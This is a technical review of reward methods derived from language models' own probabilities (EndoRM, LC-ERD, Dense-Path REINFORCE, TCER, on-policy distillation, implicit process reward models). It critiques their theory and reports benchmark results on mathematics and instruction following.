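The soft-optimal policy for the endogenous reward is the original model when the entropy bonus has the same temperature α. This follows from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, because the endogenous reward is the one they construct from the model's probabilities and its values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the simplest case, in which the reward is the scaled log-probability and every value is zero. Reinforcement learning from the original model would therefore start at the optimum, and any movement away from it would come from errors in the training procedure.

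Li, Xu and colleagues avoid this outcome by defining the improved policy as the one with the highest total reward, without the bonus, though the experts it imitates still have the bonus. This policy always writes the single most probable response to each prompt.

Whether that helps depends on the model. If a model solves a problem in only 30% of attempts but its most probable response is correct, accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. Accuracy can also fall to zero. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, with its correct solutions spread evenly over 100 wordings, so that each has a probability of 0.7%. If one wrong response has a probability of 2%, that response has the highest reward and the optimal policy always writes it.

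Settings between these extremes sharpen the original distribution. With an entropy bonus at a temperature below α, the optimal policy raises each response's original probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales. A penalty for moving away from the original model has a similar effect. If training maximizes a response's log-probability minus c times the average log-ratio to the original model, the power is 1 + 1/c. Li, Xu and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01. If training reached the optimum with undiscounted rewards, the power would be 101, which is close to always choosing the most probable response.

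They also argue that repeating the process, by reading a new endogenous reward from the improved policy and training on it, wouldn't improve the policy further, because it is already optimal for its own reward. With the entropy bonus, the same reasoning implies that the first round wouldn't improve the policy either.

### Short and predictable text

Log-probabilities are never positive, so the endogenous reward favours short responses. If two correct solutions both have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, one with 100 tokens gets a reward of −30 and one with 300 tokens gets −90, even though the longer one might be more careful. If a model ends its text immediately once in 10,000 attempts, the empty response has a log-probability of −9.2, so its reward is higher than that of either solution.

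Predictable wording scores higher than unusual wording of the same length. A token with a probability of 0.01 lowers the score by 4.6, as much as 15 average tokens in this example, even if it introduces the idea that solves the problem. The ideal score would give that token credit, and it would not rank a correct solution higher for being shorter.

Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but encourages padding. A restatement of the question consists largely of tokens with probabilities near 1, so adding one raises the average. Subtracting the log-probability under another model, as Wang, Hou and colleagues do for essays, reduces the reward for tokens that any model would predict, but it requires the reference model that the endogenous reward was meant to avoid.

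### The experiments with EndoRM

Li, Xu and colleagues first tested whether EndoRM picks the better of two responses on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, without further training. For comparison, they prompted the same model to judge responses in words. The table shows these results alongside those of the two best reward models trained specifically for the task.

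| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model, asked whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model, asked to compare two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
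| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

On average EndoRM matches the trained reward models, which is impressive for a method with no training. Its lead comes from chat. In mathematics, which matters more than the average for scoring reasoning, it is less accurate than the same model answering a yes-or-no question. It does no better than guessing on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard.

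EndoRM's scores also change with instructions. On a set of preferences from four domains, a system prompt for academic readers gave 76.9% accuracy on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment preferences, while an entertainment prompt gave 30.4% and 72.1%. This is expected of a probability, since a prompt that asks for a style makes text in that style more likely. The result is good evidence that the score depends on style, which is useful for matching readers' tastes.

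The reinforcement learning experiment started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and used a frozen copy of the same model as the reward model. The training problems came from a standard set of competition mathematics. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain was 10.7 points on Minerva, a set of science problems, and 1.4 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Li, Xu and colleagues call the results initial.

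An example response suggests one source of the gain. Before training, the model began a solution about the roots of a cubic, switched to writing Python code and invented the program's output. After training, it gave a short, clear solution. Making the most probable response more frequent would remove such wandering without improving the model's judgement of individual steps. Having the original model always pick its most probable next token would help test this, but the experiment only includes the original model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. It also doesn't include a model trained on whether answers are right.

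The experiments also depart from the theory. Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied the reward of the token at position h by 0.95 to the power h − 1, reasoning that early tokens influence later ones. They then summed these rewards into one score per response, so the experiments did not test token-level credit. Responses could run to 1,024 tokens, but the first 60 carry about 95% of the total weight, and the hundredth token's factor is 0.006. A mistake near the end of a long solution, or a wrong final answer, would hardly change the score.

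For RM-Bench they used 0.93 instead of 0.95 and a minimum weight of 0.03. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens then count about as much as the other 451 together. This weighting limits the advantage of short responses, but it also keeps the values V from cancelling, so the scores contain a part that next-token training does not determine. The values in a real network might carry useful information, but the theory does not show this, and Li, Xu and colleagues do not report results without the weights.

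They name self-reinforcing bias as the main risk, meaning that a model may reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest correcting this periodically with human feedback or rule-based checks.

### LC-ERD and "mimetic bias"

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept the theory behind the endogenous reward but argue that the reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. They call this fault mimetic bias. In one of their examples, a sign error and a later factoring error cancel, so the solution ends with the correct x = 4, and training on final answers reinforces both errors.

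They also claim that the endogenous reward is unique. They acknowledge that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a shaping term, but argue that the softmax fixes that term by normalizing over the vocabulary, leaving a single reward of minimal norm. Normalization actually leaves the shaping term undetermined. The logits determine V, but the probabilities do not determine the logits, because normalization cancels any constant added to all of them. Minimal norm would require something in training that keeps the rewards small, such as the penalty in IQ-Learn, and next-token training includes nothing that does this.

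Their remedy begins with 64 sampled solutions per problem. They keep the solutions that pass a check of the final answer and give more weight to those the model finds more probable. From the model's logits on these solutions they build a consensus distribution over next tokens, which resembles the reference model conditioned on success. For each text they then measure the divergence D, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the model in training and those of the consensus. The reward is:

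reward(token) = α × log P(token | text) + β × [D(text) − γ × D(text with the token)]

Here P comes from the original model, β is 0.1 and the discount γ is 0.95. The values V have dropped out, which removes the problem of free values. A token now gets extra credit if it brings the model's predictions closer to the consensus.

However, the log-probability keeps its full weight, and the correction is itself a shaping term. Its brackets cancel when summed with the same discount γ, except at the two ends of the response. For a fixed D, the correction can speed up learning but can't change which policy is optimal, so the optimal policy still has the mimetic bias. Any lasting change probably comes from a separate loss that pulls the model's logits towards the consensus, though changes in D during training may also contribute.

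The consensus depends on right answers, and the proof that the reward is unbiased explicitly requires a verifier or an answer key. The proof also assumes that a solution passes the check exactly when its reasoning is valid. That assumption rules out the paper's own example of two cancelling errors.

Qwen2.5-72B's reported accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% for the original model, 53.9% after training with EndoRM, 58.4% with a process reward model and 65.2% with LC-ERD. On the hardest level, the figures were 38.5%, 44.1%, 51.9% and 58.1%, respectively. Removing the consensus-based shaping from LC-ERD lowered its overall accuracy to 58.4%, so this correction apparently helps in practice.

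LC-ERD uses answer labels for every problem and EndoRM uses none, so the comparison between them is not like-for-like. A fairer test would give another method the same checked answers. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, reached 52.1%, but the main results do not include a run of ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

Chen and colleagues also report that a "logic consistency score" rose from 48.1 to 91.2. The score measures how closely a solution's steps agree with the consensus distribution, which is also the training target. A high score shows that training reached its target, but it would be just as high if the consensus contained faulty steps that happen to lead to right answers.

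## Comparing a demonstration-tuned model with a reference

The endogenous reward favours short and predictable responses because nothing offsets the penalty for each extra token. Dense-Path REINFORCE, which Li, Vu and colleagues proposed in October 2025, offsets this penalty by subtracting the token's log-probability under an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method learns only from demonstrations, without preference labels or answer keys, so its results are direct evidence of whether fine-tuning leaves a usable reward in a model.

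### From demonstrations to token scores

The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca, a public dataset in which many of the responses come from other language models. Save a checkpoint halfway through.
2. Freeze the finished model as the scoring model and the halfway checkpoint as the reference. Start the policy as a copy of the finished model.
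3. Let the policy write a response of up to 1,024 tokens to each prompt in a batch, using the same 100,000 prompts.
4. Score each token by its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway checkpoint.
5. For each token, add up the scores from that token to the end of the response, use the sum as the return in REINFORCE, and go back to step 3.

If fine-tuning made one pass over the data, it took about 390 updates at its batch size of 256. The reference and the scoring model would then be only about 195 updates apart, and the score would measure what changed during those updates.

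### How far the theory reaches

Li, Vu and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the equivalence between SFT and IQ-Learn, which lets them treat the logits as Q-values. A token's log-probability under the fine-tuned model then differs from the recovered reward only by reward shaping, so they drop the state values and keep the log-probability.

The equivalence does not extend to the next step, subtracting the reference model's log-probability. Reward shaping preserves the ranking of complete responses to a prompt, but this subtraction can change it. Suppose two responses have log-probabilities of −30 and −40 under the finished model, and −31 and −45 under the reference. The finished model gives the first response a higher probability, but the log-ratios are 1 and 5, so the second gets the higher reward.

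Li, Vu and colleagues offer two further results as reasons to trust the reward. One is a theorem that bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by a constant μ, which measures the curvature of the IRL objective's penalty on rewards and must be positive. However, the objective is equivalent to SFT only when it has no curved penalty, in which case μ is zero and the bound is infinite. Adding a curved penalty, such as IQ-Learn's squared reward, would make the theorem apply, but the training objective would no longer be SFT.

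The proof also assumes, incorrectly, that the policy at the solution matches the experts exactly. This would imply that the true reward minimizes the penalty, whatever the demonstrations contain. For a squared penalty, the minimum is a reward of zero for every token, and the best policy for a zero reward with an entropy bonus picks tokens at random, unlike competent experts. Measuring the policy's error from the solution of the penalized problem, instead of from the experts, fixes the proof but not the mismatch with SFT. The theorem also concerns the reward that maximizes the IRL objective for a given policy, but the method computes a log-ratio instead.

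The other result is a guarantee of safe improvement. If H is the length of a response, then:

gain in true reward ≥ gain in log-ratio reward − 2H × largest error of the log-ratio reward on any token

At the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the guarantee subtracts 2,048 times the largest error. Even if that error is 0.1, the average log-ratio reward per response must rise by more than 204.8 before the guarantee implies any gain. The largest error can also come from a token that the policy would almost never write.

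If the true reward is the log-probability under the finished model, as the equivalence suggests, the error on each token is the absolute value of its log-probability under the reference. A single token with probability 0.01 under the reference then makes the deduction about 9,400. The factor of 2H allows for the worst case, in which the updated policy shares no text with the old one. A small update would risk much less, but this form of the bound does not depend on the update's size. For long responses, the evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

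### Results on following instructions

Li, Vu and colleagues trained four pretrained models with Dense-Path REINFORCE and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the corresponding SFT models on three sets of prompts. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. A fourth test, MT-Bench, scores conversations from 1 to 10. They also trained a sparse version, which gives the whole sum of token scores as a reward at the end of the response. The table gives the win rate for Dense-Path REINFORCE first, then the one for the sparse version.

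| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | LIMA (%) | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, Dense-Path REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 / 57.9 | 62.5 / 60.3 | 62.7 / 60.8 | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 / 55.9 | 55.2 / 54.6 | 59.8 / 54.0 | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 / 46.6 | 60.7 / 49.8 | 59.3 / 47.3 | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 / 65.6 | 58.9 / 58.0 | 66.8 / 64.5 | 5.32 | 5.54 |

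Dense-Path REINFORCE improved on SFT in every comparison. It also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn from demonstrations and the model's own samples, in every comparison but one (MT-Bench with Gemma, where GSIL scored 5.56). The gains were consistent across model families, and the method used no new prompts or labels.

The dense version's advantage over the sparse version is weaker evidence about credit assignment than it looks. With undiscounted returns, the two versions differ only in whether a token's return includes the scores of earlier tokens. Those scores don't depend on the model's choice of the current token, so they act as a baseline and affect only the noise of the updates. Normalization and clipping in the training code make this only approximately true. Outside Mistral, the dense version led by an average of 2.1 percentage points. On Mistral, it led by 11 to 14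 points and the sparse version did worse than SFT, as one might expect if noise had disrupted training.

Token-level rewards did less well on reasoning tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic to learn a reward from expert solutions, then compares giving the policy that reward once per response, at intervals, or at every token. One reward per response worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and a reward at every token in only one. The paper suggests that token-level rewards amplify the critic's mistakes. A critic is not a log-ratio, but both infer token scores from demonstrations, so the dense version's lead in instruction following may not carry over to reasoning.

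All the evidence in the table comes from instruction-following tests judged by a language model. The judge's preferences can reflect wording and layout as well as content, and none of the four tests scores individual steps.

### Removing parts of the reward

Li, Vu and colleagues also tested a reward that keeps the value term they had dropped. Win rates fell by 1.8 to 8.9 points, with the largest losses on Mistral. In an undiscounted return the values cancel except for a baseline, so this loss again comes from noise and not from a different goal. Their formula for this variant contains no reference model, so it should have the same average update as the variant without a reference. But it beat that variant by 8 to 14 points, so the run presumably kept the reference.

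Without the reference, the reward is the token's log-probability under the finished model. Removing the reference lowered win rates by 10 to 20 points, to between 40.3% and 50.6%, and the trained model did worse than the SFT model it started from in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is consistent with the bias towards short responses, which EndoRM's position weights had limited. By contrast, when Li, Vu and colleagues varied the discount factor from 0.93 to 1, Dense-Path REINFORCE worked best with no discounting.

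They also tried checkpoints from different points in the fine-tuning run as the reference. Performance peaked when the reference had seen about half of the training samples. They explain that an early checkpoint is so weak that it inflates the scores and their variance, while a late one is too similar to the finished model to provide much signal.

What the model learns at each stage may also matter. Lambert's exercise suggests fine-tuning teaches a model to answer concisely and stop within a few hundred updates. With an early reference, much of the ratio would therefore reward format. A reference taken halfway through fine-tuning has already learned some of that format, and the part both models share cancels. The ratio still fully rewards habits the model acquires in the second half.

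### One overtime-pay sum

A single example supports the claim that the scores can find an error in reasoning. In the problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and the task is to find her pay for 45 hours. The correct response adds 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60 to get 460. Li, Vu and colleagues edited a copy by hand so that the overtime line reads 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110 and the answer is 510. They coloured every token in both responses by its log-ratio, computed from the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and its halfway checkpoint.

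The "2" before the decimal point in "2.2" got a low score, and most other tokens kept about the same score as in the correct response. The wrong final answer also scored lower than the right one. The "5" for the overtime hours scored fairly high, although 45 − 40 does not appear in the response. Li, Vu and colleagues interpret this as credit for a valid step.

This is the desired pattern, but the error is easy to spot. The problem itself contains the figure 1.2, so a model can find the mistake by comparing two numbers in the text, without checking any reasoning. The example also doesn't show how the finished model's log-probability alone would have scored the same tokens. A high score for "5" could mean that the second half of fine-tuning improved the model's subtraction, or that the demonstrations often skip such steps.

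In training, the low score for "2" would also lower the return for the correct calculation of the first 400 dollars, because each return includes all later scores.

### What the reinforcement learning step aims at

The policy starts as a copy of the scoring model, so it is not obvious what training it on the scoring model's ratio to the reference should achieve. The effect depends on the penalty for drifting. Let S, R and P be the probabilities of a whole response under the scoring model, the reference and the policy, with averages taken over responses that the policy writes.

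Suppose the penalty has weight 1 and measures distance from the reference. The training objective is then:

average of (log S − log R) − average of (log P − log R) = average of (log S − log P)

The reference model cancels out. The right side is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals the SFT model. The SFT model is therefore the optimum, and since training would start from it, training would not improve the policy.

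Now suppose the penalty has weight λ and measures distance from the SFT model. The objective is the average of (log S − log R) − λ × (log P − log S). Setting its derivative to zero for each response, under the condition that probabilities add up to 1, gives:

P ∝ S × (S / R)^(1/λ)

In log-probabilities, the optimal policy lies past the finished model, in the direction from the reference to the finished model, by 1/λ times the distance between them, so it overshoots the demonstrations. Suppose demonstrators open half of their responses with "First,", the reference is a halfway checkpoint that does so 40% of the time, and the finished model matches the demonstrators at 50%. The odds of this opening are then 1.5 times as high under the finished model as under the reference. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the optimal policy uses the opening 60% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% of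 the time with λ = 0.1.

A token that makes a correct answer more likely would gain in the same way. Extrapolation amplifies whatever changed in the second half of fine-tuning, including improvements and habits.

The penalty in Dense-Path REINFORCE takes this second form. The written loss contains no penalty, but training used OpenRLHF's implementation of REINFORCE++ with a penalty weight of 0.00001. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the penalty from the initial policy, and *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes it as a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In Dense-Path REINFORCE the initial policy is the finished SFT model, so the penalty is measured from that model, not from the halfway checkpoint.

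With λ = 0.00001, the ratio is raised to the power 100,000. If the total log-ratios of two equally probable responses differ by 0.001, the optimal policy makes the one with the higher log-ratio e^100 times as likely as the other. In effect, it always writes the response with the highest log-ratio, which may be text that neither model would ever produce. For example, a response with a probability of 10^−70 under the reference and 10^−60 under the finished model has a log-ratio of 23, whereas a sensible response might have a log-ratio of 2.

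The good results must therefore come from policies that were still near the SFT model when training ended. The small learning rate, a tenth of the fine-tuning rate, would help keep them there. Useful experiments would track quality as training continues and compare the method with a model given only more fine-tuning, which is missing from the baselines.

### A specialist against a generalist

In Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward (TCER), Wang and colleagues compare a specialist model, tuned on good examples from one domain, mainly writing, with the generalist from which it was tuned. They start from the specialist's log-probability, which on its own makes writing formulaic. They call this fault triviality bias and correct it with the log-ratio:

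reward(token) = log P(specialist) + 3 × (1 − P(specialist))² × log [P(specialist) / P(generalist)]

Adding 0.00001 to both probabilities keeps the ratio finite. The squared factor removes the correction from tokens the specialist is almost certain of. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities, and its first three rows come from the earlier examples.

| Token | Specialist | Generalist | Log-ratio | Gate | TCER reward |
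|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number "60" | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.002 | −0.04 |
| Wrong number "65" | 0.01 | 0.08 | −2.08 | 0.980 | −10.72 |
| Opening "First," | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.010 | −0.04 |
| Unusual phrase | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3.40 | 0.490 | 3.79 |

The gate removes nearly all the reward for a habit as strong as "First,", but it also removes nearly all the reward for the correct product. The unusual phrase gets by far the highest reward. In a proof, the same reward might go to a decisive idea or to a mannerism.

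For training, Wang and colleagues average the token rewards over each response and apply that score to all its tokens, so their experiments don't test token-level credit. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the comparison group also contains a response from the dataset, which means reinforcement learning still uses information from the demonstrations.

The writing experiments used nine measures, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.3 across these measures after fine-tuning, 74.2 after training on the specialist's log-probability alone and 75.9 after training with TCER. Wang and colleagues also had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The sentences that TCER scored highest included 35.8% of these, compared with 20.7% for the sentences that the log-probability scored highest.

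In mathematics, they fine-tuned on 45,000 worked solutions and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Average accuracy in mathematics (%) | After SFT | Log-probability reward | TCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |

The correction adds 1.3 and 1.7 points over using the log-probability alone. These gains are modest and reflect only final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

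In an ablation on writing, Wang and colleagues removed the log-probability and kept only the gated ratio. The average fell to 68.3, and the model did worse than the SFT model on all nine measures. When they kept the log-probability and removed the gate, the average was 72.3, the same as after SFT. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, by contrast, the ratio alone worked and the log-probability alone hurt performance.

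Length is probably part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short responses that made the log-probability so harmful in the other method. Their reference is also further from the scoring model, so the ratio reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, including the formatting learned early on. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, and the ablation does not include the ratio without a gate. But the ablation does show that a ratio of this kind is not automatically a good reward, even for writing.

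### The current policy as the reference

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores a student's own text, uses the current student as the reference. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) point out in *D²-OPD* that the average reward over the student's possible next tokens is never positive and reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. The reward therefore has a natural stopping point, which the ratio of two frozen models lacks. Using the current policy as the reference would be useless in Dense-Path REINFORCE, because the policy starts out identical to the scoring model and every token would score zero.

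Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is the weight-1 case derived above, whichever fixed model serves as the reference. The reference begins to matter when the log-ratio reward has a weight w other than 1. The optimum is then:

log P = log S + (w − 1) × (log S − log R) + constant

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same result for the choice of a single token. When w = 1 + 1/λ, the result becomes the extrapolation formula for Dense-Path REINFORCE.

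Yang and colleagues tested several weights. Their student was a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning based on the correctness of its mathematics answers. Across four sets of competition problems, the student averaged 15.4% before distillation and the teacher averaged 46.0%. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 46.5%, and a weight of 1.25 raised it to 48.0%. The teacher reached only 46.9% after another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead.

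A weight of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy, and responses grew longer as the weight increased. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student exploits tokens whose log-ratio is inflated by bias. The successful setting corresponds to a λ of 4 and the unstable one to 2, while Dense-Path REINFORCE used 0.00001. These values are not strictly comparable, because log-ratio sizes and training procedures differ, but they suggest that the ratio can safely be extrapolated only slightly when training gets close to its optimum.

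Reading a reward from these teachers is also better justified than reading one from a model trained only on demonstrations. Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes a reward r for the whole response minus a penalty, with weight β, for diverging from the starting model. The optimal policy is then proportional to the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), so the log-ratio between the two is r/β minus a constant that depends on the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao et al., 2026) uses this identity to extract a reward from a pair of checkpoints.

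If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is very small, the optimal policy writes almost only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. It is then the ideal scoring model, the reference conditioned on success. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) cautions that real training may not reach this optimum. SFT has no such identity because it trains without a reward.

Feng and colleagues used a small model as the reference and the same model after reinforcement learning as the scoring model, or teacher. They trained a larger student, with seven billion parameters, on the log-probability ratio of the two. Before this training, the student scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and the teacher scored 51.3%. Distillation towards the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, since the student also copied the teacher's weaknesses. Training on the ratio raised the student's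 score to 63.1%. The ratio subtracts the log-probabilities of the teacher before reinforcement learning, which removes the weaknesses it already had then. Distillation subtracts the student's log-probabilities instead, which leaves those weaknesses in the reward.

The penalty needed a weight between 0.5 and 2.5, much stronger than in Dense-Path REINFORCE. When it was too weak, the student could drift into text that both small models gave low probabilities, where the ratio is large but unreliable. Accuracy did not consistently rise with average reward. Raising the limit on training responses from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the direction of the ratio but lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 45.6%.

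Fang and colleagues compared references using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the pretrained Qwen3-4B as the student, and limited how far the target could move from the teacher at each token. The average score on three competitions was 45.1% with the initial student as the reference, 44.3% with the teacher's pretrained checkpoint, and 47.2% with a mixture that gives more weight to whichever reference is nearer the teacher. It was 34.2% without extrapolation and 42.7% without the distance limits. In this experiment, using a reference mattered more than which one was used. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points between references may be due to chance.

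Other comparisons favour the teacher's own earlier checkpoint as the reference. Yang and colleagues found that it gave consistently better results than the student's starting point when a larger teacher trained a smaller student. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) found, in a token-by-token comparison, that the teacher's change from its base model tracked correct reasoning more reliably than the gap between teacher and student. Part of the evidence is hand-picked words in example solutions, such as "joins" and "values together", on which the two signals pointed in opposite directions.

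With the current policy as the reference, a token's score should shrink as the student learns from the teacher. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that up to 18% of the tokens in the student's output still showed a large gap between student and teacher after training had levelled off. These tokens supplied a disproportionate share of the gradient, but interventions on them showed that they contributed almost nothing to the student's reasoning performance.

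## Training the ratio on right and wrong answers

A scoring model that learns only from demonstrations gets no training in distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. The implicit process reward model (PRM) of Yuan and colleagues learns this distinction, but only from labels for whole solutions.

### Two precursors

The idea grew out of work on human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a model on pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method starts from the same identity that lets researchers recover a reward by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. When training penalizes drift from the reference model with weight β, the reward of a response equals β times the log of the ratio between the optimal policy's probability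 for that response and the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

In the usual model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the constant cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the log-ratio into a loss on preference pairs and trains the language model until the preferred responses tend to have the higher ratio. The trained model is an improved policy, and its log-ratio to the reference model also works as a reward.

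DPO treats a whole response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis of its log-ratio to single tokens. If the trained model is optimal for some token-level reward, a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in soft value from before the token to after it. Adding this change is a form of reward shaping, so the log-ratio is one of many rewards for which the trained model is optimal. It credits the token at which the expected total reward changes.

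Their evidence that these token scores can locate errors is qualitative. In one example, a summary of a Reddit post says that the writer named a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars in an interview and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on preferences between summaries, singled out both changes and scored the other tokens much as before. As with the overtime-pay sum, the model could find the wrong number by comparing it with other numbers in the text.

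### The recipe

Yuan and colleagues replaced the preferences with an answer key:

1. Have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and mark them by their final answers.
2. Copy the same model to make the scoring model, and keep the original frozen as the reference.
3. Add up the token log-ratios of each solution, multiply by β = 0.05, and train the scoring model so that this total predicts the mark.
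4. To score one step of a new solution, add up the log-ratios of that step's tokens alone and multiply by β.

The value of β was found by trial, and four losses were tested for the third step. Cross-entropy treats a solution's total as the log-odds that the solution is right, so it pushes the totals of right solutions above zero and those of wrong solutions below zero. DPO only pushes the total of a right solution above that of a wrong solution to the same problem, so a problem whose eight solutions are all right or all wrong contributes nothing. NCA also uses such pairs, while KTO, like cross-entropy, takes solutions one at a time.

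### A three-line proof

The case for using partial sums depends on a proposition that Yuan and colleagues prove by induction, though a shorter proof is possible. Let S and R be probabilities under the scoring model and the reference model, and let "rest" be any completion of a partial solution.

exp(total / β) = [S(text so far) / R(text so far)] × [S(rest | text so far) / R(rest | text so far)]

average of the last factor over the rests that R writes = sum of R × (S / R) = sum of S = 1

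average of exp(total / β) = S(text so far) / R(text so far) = exp(partial sum / β)

Taking logarithms shows that the partial sum equals β × log [average of exp(total / β)], where the average is over continuations sampled from the reference model. This is a soft value of the total, and for a finished solution it equals the total.

The proof assumes only that the scoring model's probabilities add up to 1 and that the reference gives every text some probability, so the identity holds even for two networks with random weights. In the earlier example, the demonstrator's habit gave approach A a log-ratio of −1.61. If the scoring model and the reference agree on everything after that choice, every solution that uses A also totals −1.61 before multiplying by β, whether its answer is right or wrong. The identity holds exactly, even though A succeeds four times as often as B.

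Yuan and colleagues describe the partial sum as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. Here, "outcome reward" means the total that the scoring model has learned, which may not match the mark from the answer key. If the learned totals are accurate to within some margin on every continuation, the partial sums are accurate to within the same margin. This condition is demanding because the expectation averages exponentials, so at β = 0.05, a continuation whose total is too high by 0.23 counts a hundred times as much as it should.

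Training also checks the totals of only eight solutions per problem. In principle, the totals of all possible solutions would determine every token's score, but eight leave many of the scores undetermined, because the same total can come from a few tokens or from many. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the local credits "weakly identified" for this reason, and train the scoring model on every prefix instead.

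A second proposition compares the partial sum with the step labels of Math-Shepherd. For fixed totals, the soft value lies between the average total and the highest total that any continuation reaches. It approaches the average as β grows and the highest total as β shrinks. Yuan and colleagues argue that this protects it from the errors of Math-Shepherd's two labelling methods, one too generous to a step and the other too harsh, but a value between two flawed estimates can still be inaccurate. For two given models, changing β only rescales all the scores, so the proposition compares different scoring models, not the same model at different values of β.

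### A limit on the scores of right solutions

The partial sum is zero before the first token, so the identity requires the average of exp(score/β) over the reference's solutions to equal 1 on every prompt, where "score" means the total for a whole solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues state that the same condition fixes the constant in their reward.

Suppose the reference solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts. Right solutions then contribute p times their own average of exp(score/β), and this can't exceed 1 because wrong solutions never contribute a negative amount. So the average over right solutions is at most 1/p. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, which gives:

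average score of right solutions ≤ β × ln(1/p)

The last column of the table converts the highest possible average into a probability in the way that the cross-entropy loss does.

| Share of attempts the reference gets right | Highest average score of right solutions, β = 0.05 | Predicted chance that such a solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005 | 50.1% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 50.9% |
| 10% | 0.115 | 52.9% |
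| 1% | 0.230 | 55.7% |

The log-ratio of a wrong solution has no lower limit, because the scoring model can give that solution an arbitrarily small probability. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. As the penalty for moving away from the current model shrinks, one ideal update multiplies the probability of right answers by a factor that approaches 1/p, where p is the current model's probability of answering correctly, while the factor for wrong answers shrinks exponentially.

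This asymmetry doesn't prevent good rankings. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a scoring model could give every right solution 0.035 and every wrong one −0.965, a gap of 1. DPO's loss depends only on the gap. Cross-entropy also pushes the scores of right solutions well above zero, which the ratio can't achieve on the reference's own solutions. Their average score could be high enough to predict a 90% chance of being right only on problems that the reference solves less than once in 10^19 attempts.

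The limit matters more for credit. If the reference model solves a problem half of the time, the step scores in a correct solution add up to at most 0.035 on average, which is β times the total under the ideal scoring model. A step can score higher than that only if other steps have negative scores. Most of the information in a well-trained ratio must therefore be in the penalties, and a sound step will often score about zero.

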